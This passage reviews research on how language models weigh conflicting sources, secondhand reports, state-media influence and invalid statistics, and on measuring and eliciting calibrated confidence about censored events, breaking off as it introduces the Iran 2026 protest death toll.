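Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but that state control of the media best explains all six. That seems right for China, where they found the text, showed that it can change a model, and observed the expected difference in commercial models. The evidence for the other countries is weaker because it includes only the last of these findings.

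All six studies measure how favorable an answer is rather than whether it is true, so they don't show how accurately models describe hidden events. A model could praise a government's institutions and still describe its famines accurately. The studies also provide little evidence about the effects of deletion. Researchers can search a training set for state-written articles, but a deleted account, such as Ai Fen's of the Wuhan outbreak, would leave no text to match.

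If state media does lower a model's starting estimate for an embarrassing event, the effect could be large. In the earlier example, the doctor's warning raised a 5% estimate to about 51%. The same warning would raise a 1% estimate to only about 17%. A user can check for this influence by asking the question again in another language. If the answers differ, the user knows that at least one needs checking, but not which one.

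### Rank and repetition

A search tool may give a language model documents that contradict each other, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open-weight models resolve such conflicts. Each model read two small tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed on one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers recorded the probability it gave each answer, then labeled the tables with invented sources and measured how much the probabilities changed.

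Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models still usually picked one of the two tables, although nothing in the tables could settle the question.

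This ranking makes sense for a date of birth, since a civil registry probably has the correct date and has no reason to falsify it. But a model that applied it to the first days of the Wuhan outbreak would have ranked the health commission's reassurance above Li Wenliang's warning.

Repetition could reverse the ranking. The researchers set a government table against a claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

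| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift toward it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One table with two users' names on it | About 6 points | Government still favored |
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | About 34 points | Social media favored |
| Two identical tables from the same user | About 30 points | Social media favored |

The models responded mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of witnesses. They changed their answer when the same user's table appeared twice, although the second copy added no evidence. A second person who agrees can add real evidence, but the models barely responded to a second name on one table.

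A state with a hundred newspapers has both advantages in this test, because its bulletin comes from the top-ranked kind of source and appears many times. Repetition could also work against an accurate official figure. After the Chernobyl accident, a search for the death toll might have returned ten articles repeating the rumor of 2,000 deaths and one with the official count of two.

Telling models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually didn't restore their original ranking of sources. Additional training worked better and, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition in one small model, Gemma-3-4B, by up to 79.2%. The researchers designed this training to preserve the model's existing preferences, including its preference for governments. It would therefore keep the model from favoring a rumor just because it is repeated, without making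 the model more skeptical of a censored bulletin. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend their ranking as a standard. They point out that no ranking suits every context, and that outside interests can capture institutions.

### Knowing which source is reliable

A model that ranks sources by type may still fail to distinguish a more accurate newspaper from a less accurate one. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this with 132 real news sites. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that one of the sites had given a figure, anywhere from a third to three times the true value, and asked again.

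A model has good source discernment if it changes its estimate more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, the correlation between a site's reliability and how much the models changed their estimates was only 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with the site's popularity was about twice as large, at 0.07, but still weak. When two sites of different reliability made the same claim, the models changed their estimates more for the more reliable one only 51% or 52% of the time.

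Larger and newer models were better at accepting a figure that was closer to the truth than their own, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. GPT-5 had the best score of the 13 models for recognizing helpful figures, though its source discernment was 0.03, about average.

The models could rate the sites' reliability better than these results suggest. When the researchers asked them to rate each site before answering, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with established reliability scores. The models' answers then depended moderately on those ratings. But the ratings were often wrong, so source discernment, as measured by the established scores, rose only to 0.09.

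A model might reasonably doubt the user rather than the news site, since the user could be misquoting it. To check for this, the researchers told GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini that a web search had verified the quotation. The results were similar.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found, because the two experiments varied different things. Schuster and colleagues compared a government agency with a social media user on a subject the model knew nothing about, while Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news sites with each other on questions where the model already had an estimate. A model can respond to the label "government" and still ignore how often a particular source has been right.

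In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) put each source's record in the prompt, so models did not need to remember anything about real sources. In their invented scenarios, two sources contradict each other. One source was correct in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and left everything else the same. A model that had to choose should side with the source with the better record, so the swap should change its choice.

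| Model | How often it identified the more reliable source | How far the swap changed its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All six models could identify the source with the better record, but Qwen3.8-27B did not use that information. A developer who only asked a model to rate its sources could easily miss this problem.

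Better prompts helped two of the Qwen models a great deal. Restating the relevant facts raised the effect of the swap on Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to about 26. Organizing the facts by source and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to either change.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models notice when two reports share a source. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points. Adding a second speaker who relayed the same original record changed them by about 6 points, and adding one with a separate record changed them by about 59. These results are close to what the theory of independent witnesses recommends, and much better than those with repeated tables. One likely reason is that the scenarios specified which record each speaker was relaying. In practice, journalists covering a massacre seldom mention that they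 all relied on the same refugee.

In another experiment, from *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a source reports the probability that a coin will land heads. The prompt says that the source's earlier reports were accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. The model should give the less accurate source less weight from the start, and should abandon either source's claim if later tosses contradict it. Of six open-weight models that the researchers tested closely, only Qwen3-32B did both.

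Li and colleagues found that the form of the evidence also mattered. They gave nine models the results of 64 tosses, either as a full list or as a summary of the totals, and measured how many new tosses it took to outweigh them. The number should be 64 in both cases, but it ranged from 20 to 53 for the list and from 9 to 151 for the summary. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the totals, the range narrowed to between 58 and 67.

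The same problem could arise with witnesses, though they are more complicated than coin tosses. Sixty-four interview transcripts may affect a model's answer very differently from the sentence "64 witnesses described the shooting", even if the sentence summarizes those transcripts. Asking the model to list and count the witnesses before it gives an estimate might reduce the difference.

### Statistics that cannot be right

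Both official and unofficial accounts often contain exact numbers. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models check such numbers before relying on them. Six models each gave an estimate after reading a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. The researchers varied how one source, usually an analyst, supported a figure that the others disputed.

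In one version, the analyst studied 2,400 customers and reported that about 75% stayed with the company, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. That interval is impossibly narrow, at 0.06 points wide, because a sample of that size should give one about 3.5 points wide.

The researchers scored each model from 0, if it followed the other sources, to 1, if it followed the analyst. When no other source supported the analyst, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 and 0.48. Across all six models, compared with describing the method without statistics, adding impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

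The models often caught the problem when they reviewed the analyst's claim by itself. All six identified the impossible confidence interval at least 95% of the time. They did much worse on an impossible result from an advertising study, which takes more specialized knowledge to spot. The best model caught it only 23% of the time. In the group chat, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the customer figures in its written reasoning in about 15% of cases, and it still endorsed the analyst in about two-thirds of those.

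Pradhan and Goley also tried telling the models to check the statistics. The results appear mixed in their figures, although they concluded that the instruction made the models skeptical of everything. When told to verify the numbers, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by only 0.05 for valid ones. With a full checklist, GPT-5.4's fell by 0.22 and 0.04. Both models became more selective, though imperfectly. The checklist made Qwen 32B rely more on the analyst whether the statistics were impossible or valid.

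The result for an analyst who gave no supporting method or statistics may matter even more for testimony. Depending on the model, between 7% and 36% of answers named that analyst as the most credible source. When the analyst gave impossible statistics, the range was 76% to 100%. A villager who says that soldiers shot the neighbors also offers no method or statistics. If models treat such a statement like the analyst's unsupported figure, they will judge it less credible than an official report with a table of false numbers, and also less credible than a rumor with a death toll as exact as the 4,632 at Timișoara. The experiment used only business and public health estimates, so whether this happens with eyewitness accounts is still unknown.

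### "Someone said that"

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether models give secondhand information less weight. A model read a short description of an everyday scene and gave the probability that a statement about it was true. In a separate conversation, the model read the same description with one sentence added, which either supported the statement or counted against it, and gave the probability again. The added sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that."

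Jhang ran 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings and a way of running it. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and smaller open-weight models. When the model had "learned" the new information, its estimate moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points, depending on the configuration. In 13 of the 15 configurations, it moved 2 to 9 points less when "someone said" the same thing. Jhang could not establish a difference for gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3.5-4B.

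For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average movement fell from 25.3 points to about 20, a cut of roughly one-fifth. That is the right cut for reports that are true 80% of the time, assuming a false report would have left the estimate unchanged. It may be reasonable for a remark about a street scene, but it would be far too small for the bird flu rumors that the World Health Organization logged in 2004, of which 23% proved true. The sentences in the experiment gave no information about the speaker's reliability, so the data cannot show whether any model's cut was too large or too small.

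Some estimates also moved the wrong way, which the average doesn't show. When the information was secondhand, these reversals rose from 9.2% to 11.7% of cases with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% with OLMo-2-7B. They also became more common in the other five configurations for which Jhang reports this comparison. In such a case, a report that someone saw guards shoot a prisoner would lower the model's estimate of the probability that a shooting happened. That is reasonable only if people are more likely to report a shooting when none happened than when one did, and an unnamed "someone" gives no reason to think that.

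The models discounted different kinds of secondhand information. OLMo-2-7B gave much less weight to secondhand information that supported the statement, but full weight to secondhand information against it. GPT-6.1 Sol mostly discounted secondhand information against the statement. Jhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the results and treats it as exploratory. If the pattern is real, telling every model to trust hearsay less, or more, would help some models and make others worse.

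### True reports and unsupported conclusions

A model can also reach an unsupported conclusion when every report it reads is accurate. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, studied 1,090 rumors from six news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and Putin's absence in 2015. They tested agents, which are models that gather and summarize information for a user. Each agent read a series of truthful posts chosen to suggest a rumor without stating it. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumor in more than 65% of runs.

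In one example, the posts placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, near the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. The agent concluded that he was the first victim and gave its interpretation of the posts a confidence of 0.92, but the posts did not establish the order of the deaths. People made a similar mistake at Timișoara, where the shootings and the bodies were both real but the connection people drew between them was false.

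Acceptance stayed above 50% even when five agents took a majority vote or when another model reviewed their reports. The five agents had all read the same posts, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

The experiment counted how often agents accepted claims that no single post established. Such claims could still be true, so this is different from how often the agents believed something false. Hu and colleagues also tested a program that warns the agent when no single post directly supports a claim. It improved the agents' decisions about what to accept by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

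A rule that strict would cause problems in a closed country, where investigators often have to combine fragments of evidence. No single document in the Corfu Channel case stated that Albania knew about the mines, and no single gravestone in Sverdlovsk showed that anthrax had escaped from Compound 19. A model should be able to draw such conclusions, but its answer should separate what the reports establish from what the model has inferred.

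### Which models the results describe

Many of these results concern models that companies have since replaced:

| Study | Main models tested | Still current in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, Llama 2 13B | No, but the pattern held in newer models |
| Schuster and colleagues | Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Gemma 3 | Mostly not |
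| Ashkinaze and colleagues | GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x7B, Qwen2.5 | No |
| Pradhan and Goley | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B, OLMo 3.1 Think | Mostly not |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3, Kimi-K2.6, InternVL3.5, Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 | Partly |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3, Qwen3 to Qwen3.8 | Partly |
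| Jhang | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gpt-oss-120b, smaller open-weight models | Mostly recent |

The 14 models in the study of truthful posts came from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

The commercial models in the *Nature* paper are "essentially retired," according to Good Authority, so the researchers repeated their analyses with newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic and added models from DeepSeek and Grok. They report that the findings held. GPT-5.5, for example, showed the same relationship between press freedom and favorable answers in 38 countries.

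Nobody has done the same for most of the other experiments, so newer models may still have these problems. GPT-6 Sol followed the sources' records perfectly where GPT-5.4 almost ignored them, but Qwen3.8-27B made no more use of them than Qwen3.5-27B did. Ashkinaze and colleagues found no improvement in source discernment in newer models.

### The missing test

No model in the studies described here was told that the official source is censored. The government agencies in *Whose Facts Win?* are invented, and they have no reason to lie about a birthday or the height of a building. Experiments that give the model a source's accuracy rate come closest, but a single rate describes a censored newspaper poorly, because the newspaper might be right about 95% of what it prints, including the weather and soccer results, and still deny every massacre.

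The experiments also don't test whether a model treats the lack of an official record as evidence that nothing happened, because each one gives the model at least one claim to evaluate. Most were in English, on subjects people can discuss without risking prison. Other factors also affect how models answer questions about real political events, such as a developer's rules about when a model should refuse to answer.

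Models may do worse on closed countries. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models' initial answers were much more accurate for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, than for other countries. The models also made better use of outside information on subjects where they were already accurate. If this also holds for testimony, models will handle it worst for closed countries, where people need it most.

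This would not be hard to test directly. Researchers could give a model a witness's account of a massacre and a government's denial, ask how likely it is that the massacre happened, and ask again after adding information about how that government behaves. A model that followed the earlier table of denials would give a much higher estimate for a government that denies everything than for one that seldom denies the truth. Researchers could then replace the denial with silence to test whether the model also accounts for missing records.

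The test would also need some false rumors, such as the claim that drinking alcohol protects people from COVID-19. Chinese officials had little reason to lie when they denied this claim, so telling the model that they censor political news should barely change its estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. If the estimate rose as much as it did for the massacre, the model would just be giving more credence to any claim a censor denies.

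## Calibrating confidence when the truth is withheld

Even if a model is right to raise its estimate, the new estimate may still be badly wrong. If it moves from 30% to 70% after a government denies everything, the direction is right, but 70% might be far too high. Checking this requires comparing many such estimates with what turned out to be true.

### Measuring calibration

The usual way to measure calibration is to group answers by stated confidence. Suppose a model gives 50 claims a probability of 90% and another 50 a probability of 60%. If 40 of the first group and 30 of the second are true, the model is overconfident by 10 points in the first group and exactly right in the second. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 5 points, or 0.05. Researchers call this the expected calibration error. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calculates it with ten groups.

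A perfectly calibrated model can still be of little use. The World Health Organization logged 40 bird flu rumors in 2004, and nine were true. A model that gave every rumor a probability of 22.5% would have been perfectly calibrated, but its estimates would not have helped anyone decide which rumors to investigate first.

The Brier score also rewards telling true claims from false ones. It is the average, over all the claims, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A lower score is better. An estimate of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the claim is true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is false. The table applies both measures to the bird flu rumors. Of the 16 rumors about animals, 8 were true, and of the 24 about people, 1 was true.

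| Probability given | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every rumor | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| 22.5% for every rumor | 0 | 0.174 |
| 50% for rumors about animals, 4% for those about people | Almost 0 | 0.124 |

A model also can't improve its expected Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating its confidence. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 95% gives 0.27. Statisticians call scores with this property "proper".

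### Claims that nobody settles

Both measures need to know which claims were true. Under suppression most claims are never settled, and the settled ones are not typical.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 claims about massacres a 70% probability of being true. The model is overconfident, because only 60 are true. Real massacres leave evidence, so investigators eventually settle 40% of the true claims but only 10% of the false ones, which comes to 24 true claims and 4 false ones. A researcher who scored only those 28 would find that 86% were true and wrongly conclude that the model was underconfident. Since the other 72 claims could each be true or false, the settled claims show only that between 24% and 96% of the full 100 are true.

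Most settled claims are also about governments that have fallen. A model that is well calibrated on Soviet rumors may not be well calibrated on North Korean ones, which nobody can check yet.

Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing cases in which the right probability follows from the stated facts. In one item from *Latent Coherence* (2026), claims of a certain kind are true 30% of the time. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. Two sources, including the *Vigoum Gazette*, report that a textile plant will stay open, and a third reports that it will close. Given the sources' past records, the correct probability of closure is 30.7%. It falls to 11.4% if the *Gazette* proves careful and rises to 37.4% if it proves careless. A test like this can show whether a model combines reports correctly, but it supplies the base rate and the sources' accuracy, which an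 outsider doesn't know about a closed country.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models teaches them to guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

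*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini still had slightly higher accuracy.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains why models invent facts. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but it can't work out a person's birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should invent at least 20% of birthdays after its initial training and before any further training. The names and dates in a samizdat typescript that survives in one copy are facts of this kind, so a model is especially likely to make up details where there is the least evidence.

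Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If it should answer only when it is more than 75% confident, a right answer should earn one point and a wrong answer should lose three. A guess with exactly a 75% chance of being right then earns an average of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as "I don't know." With the penalty stated, the model can guess in a quiz and decline to answer when mistakes are serious.

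A confidence threshold would remove the reward for bluffing, but a single threshold is too crude for testimony. With a threshold of 75%, a model should answer "I don't know" whether it thinks a rumored massacre is 30% or 70% likely, but someone deciding whether to leave town needs to know which.

### Getting a probability from a model

The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. Jhang cites earlier research in which models mostly gave confidence levels between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), the strongest models' stated probabilities alone predicted most of what could be predicted about their other answers. The numbers are therefore consistent with the models' behavior, but they can still be too high.

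Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When misleading context was added, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%. Agreement is an even weaker sign of truth when a censor has shaped the training text.

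A model can also give several estimates with a weight for each. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its single estimate was 2%. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave figures from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

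On problems with a known correct probability, asking models for several estimates with weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for several estimates without weights. Having the model briefly work through the arithmetic left almost no error, but those problems, unlike a real rumor, supplied all the numbers needed for the calculation.

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues gave a small Qwen model one point for a correct answer, then subtracted the Brier score of its stated confidence. A correct answer with full confidence earned 1 point, and a wrong one lost 1. A wrong answer with no confidence earned 0, so the model gained nothing by being wrong on purpose. Answering each training question required two particular paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both from two-thirds of the questions.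 The model therefore had to learn to notice when evidence was missing, as it would need to when records are closed.

| Training | Calibration error, familiar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely affected accuracy on familiar questions (62.1% with it, 63.0% without). On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence was still off by an average of 21 points, and testimony from a closed country would probably be unfamiliar. This kind of training also requires known answers. If a developer took them from a censored state's records, the model would learn to give the censor's answers with confidence.

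### A test with opened files

A more direct test would use claims made under censorship that opened files or later investigations settled. For the Sverdlovsk outbreak, researchers could show a model the émigré magazine *Possev*'s 1980 story, the Soviet statement about contaminated meat and Zhores Medvedev's doubts in New Scientist. They would leave out the CIA's 1979 report because it was secret. The model would estimate the probability that the anthrax came from a military site. Researchers could repeat this for hundreds of claims and calculate the model's Brier score.

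Nobody seems to have published such a test for censored claims. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested nine open-weight models on 216 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The models could search only Reddit posts written before a set date, usually no later than the day before betting closed. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B's score, for example, fell from 0.234 to 0.179 (lower is better).

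Searching made the models less accurate on entertainment questions, nearly all of which asked whether a song would reach number one. Most songs don't, so a model that answered "no" was usually right. When the models searched, they found excited posts from fans and treated them as evidence. A model could make the same mistake with rumors of a coup, which are common and exciting even though coups are rare.

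### What the model already knows

Any recent model has probably read that anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and telling it to forget this doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only information from before 2023 and compared their forecasts of events covered in their training text with their forecasts of later events. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores, and 33% for politics and geopolitics.

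The later events might simply have been harder to predict, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training text did not, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions that were new to both.

The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned anything after the cutoff, so checking it for such mentions would miss much of the problem. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) includes a check of this kind, in which a model looks for signs that a confident, correct forecast relied on knowing the outcome.

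A more reliable solution is to train a model only on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built one from books and other documents published up to 1913. They also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. A model trained only on text from before August 1942 could fairly judge the Riegner telegram. But such models can still contain later knowledge. Another model, with a 1930 cutoff, correctly named the American president in 1936. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports better results, with no model correctly predicting a president or major event after its cutoff.

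Models trained on old text are also less capable. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronologic* that these models did best at recognizing plausible answers for a historical period but could not compete with commercial models at writing their own. A good score from such a model would be weak evidence about the chatbots people use.

Search tools can reveal the answer too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, probably because later interest in it had affected the search engine's rankings. A fixed archive with a simple word search would avoid this. The cleanest option is to use files released after a model's training ends, but researchers might wait years for enough of them.

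### Choosing the claims

The wording of a question can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues criticize questions that other researchers had written from news reports. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would ask in advance. The question "Did anthrax escape from Compound 19 on Monday 2 April 1979?" has the same fault.

Famous cases are a poor test of calibration. As with the five compared earlier, most are famous because the accusations proved true, so a model that believed every accusation would do well on them. A better test would use every checkable claim from a source compiled at the time, such as one year of an émigré magazine, collected before anyone looks up which were true. That would include *Possev*'s false report of an accident in Novosibirsk as well as its more accurate one about Sverdlovsk.

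The test should also keep claims with weak or misleading evidence. Ye and colleagues kept only questions with strong evidence in the archive. They judged that strength partly by how well the evidence supported the actual outcome. This made sense for studying search, but in a test of testimony it would remove many of the cases where witnesses were wrong.

### When the files are wrong

Declassified files can be incomplete or false, as the Soviet camps' death records were. If researchers count a claim as false whenever the files don't mention it, they will penalize models for assigning high confidence to true claims that the files omit.

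Suppose a model gives each of 100 claims a probability of 80%, and 80 are true, but the files confirm only 60. A second model gives each of the same claims a probability of 60%.

| | Score against the truth | Score against the files |
|---|---|---|
| Model that says 80% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Model that says 60% | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The first model is better but scores worse against the files, so a developer who relied on these scores would choose the second, which trusts the state's records too much.

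The answer key therefore needs evidence from outside the files, such as interviews, graves and other physical traces. Researchers should mark a claim as unsettled when that evidence is missing, and report how the scores would change if the unsettled claims were all true or all false. When the answer is a number, the key may have to use a range, such as Ellman's estimate of deaths in the Great Terror.

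### Base rates from similar cases

When a model can't check whether a claim is true, it can still start from how often similar claims have proved true. This base rate greatly affects the result. In one set of Jhang's problems, the evidence appears 90% of the time when a claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. Once the evidence appears, the correct probability that the claim is true is about 8% if 1% of such claims are true, 50% if 10% are, and 79% if 30% are.

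It is often unclear which past cases count as similar. In the bird flu register, 23% of all rumors were true, compared with 50% of those about animals and 4% of those about people. A narrower group fits the new claim better but contains fewer cases. The 4% comes from a single true rumor, so one more would have doubled it.

A model must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. The 23% is the share of *rumored* outbreaks that proved real, so it already reflects the rumor. A model that starts from 23% can raise its estimate if an independent witness comes forward, but not because of the rumor itself.

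There is no measured base rate for rumored massacres in closed countries, so a model can try a low one and a high one and see whether its conclusion changes. If the resulting probabilities are as far apart as 8% and 79%, giving a single figure would hide how much it depends on a guessed base rate.

### A range for a death toll

A death toll given as a single number looks more certain than it is, and when people give a range instead, they tend to make it too narrow. Jhang cites a 2010 study by Haran and colleagues, who reduced this narrowness by having people assign a probability to every interval across the whole range of possible values.

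A reader in early 1980 who had seen *Possev*'s claim of 30 to 40 deaths a day in Sverdlovsk, and who knew that such figures are often far too high, might have given these invented probabilities:

| Deaths | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 5% |
| 10 to 99 | 35% |
| 100 to 999 | 35% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 20% |
| 10,000 or more | 5% |

The reader would then be 90% confident that the toll was between 10 and 9,999, and would think it three times as likely to be below 1,000 as above. The range is very wide, but it includes the 66 deaths that investigators later listed, far fewer than *Possev*'s figure of about 1,000. Each interval is ten times as large as the one before because unofficial death tolls tend to be wrong by a multiple, which an estimate of "1,000, give or take 200" would not allow for.

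Researchers can check ranges for calibration as well. If a model gives many ranges with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should contain the true figure. Researchers should also prefer narrower ranges, since a range from zero to a million would nearly always contain the true figure but give the reader no useful information.

The model should specify which casualties its range includes. The totals for deaths in the first week, all eventual deaths, and deaths and injuries combined can differ enormously, as they did in reports about Chernobyl.

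### Grading the source and the claim

Intelligence services also have to report doubtful claims to people who must act on them. Many use the Admiralty code, a system that began in British naval intelligence and that NATO later adopted. It gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information:

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
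| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | No basis for judging | 6 | No basis for judging |

Grading the source and the report separately can preserve a disagreement that a single verdict would hide. An American official who believed Riegner's description of the informant but found the plan incredible could have graded the telegram B5, meaning a usually reliable source with an improbable report. That grade would have suggested looking for more evidence, whereas "war rumor" suggested ignoring the telegram. The scale also distinguishes sources whose reliability can't be judged (F) from unreliable ones (E), so an anonymous witness with no track record need not be treated as a known liar.

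The code has some of the same weaknesses as language models. One letter cannot describe a source that is honest only on some subjects, and "confirmed by other sources" is misleading if those sources copied each other. If "improbable" means that a report contradicts what officials already believe, true reports of unprecedented crimes will get low grades.

People also struggle to judge the two grades separately. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied reports from a US Army field exercise and found that the letter and number usually matched, as in B2. Either reliable sources nearly always sent credible reports, or the raters let one judgment determine the other. In a 1975 study by Michael Samet, army officers disagreed considerably about how likely a report with a given grade was to be true.

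### Fixing the meaning of "likely"

Ordinary words for probability cause similar confusion. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility." An official asked Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst who had helped write the estimate, what the phrase meant. Kent had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their odds ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favor (Kent, *Words of Estimative Probability*, 1964).

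American intelligence agencies now follow a directive that gives each phrase a range:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive also tells analysts not to state a probability and their confidence in the evidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A fair coin landing heads and an unverified rumor being true can both warrant a probability of 50%, but one new witness could greatly change the estimate for the rumor.

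A fixed scale for probability phrases helps only if readers use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to interpret sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has such a scale. Even with the scale available, people took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numbers beside the words.

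## What a model should say: four policies compared

A calibrated estimate is useful only if the model states it. When a user asks about an event that a government has hidden, a developer could have the model repeat the official version, list each side's claims without judging them, decline to answer, or weigh the evidence, give an estimate and explain its reasons.

These policies lead to very different answers when a user asks how many people died in the protests in Iran in January 2026. Published figures range from about 3,000 to more than 36,000.

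### The death toll in Iran

Protests over the economy began in Iran on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). On the evening of 8 January the government shut down the internet, mobile phones and landlines, and killings reportedly rose sharply soon afterward. On 17 January the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, acknowledged that "thousands of people" had died. Four days later state television carried the first official total, 3,117. *Iran offers first government-issued death toll from security crackdown on protesters* (De Ruiter, 2026) describes this total as far lower than the figures from activists abroad.

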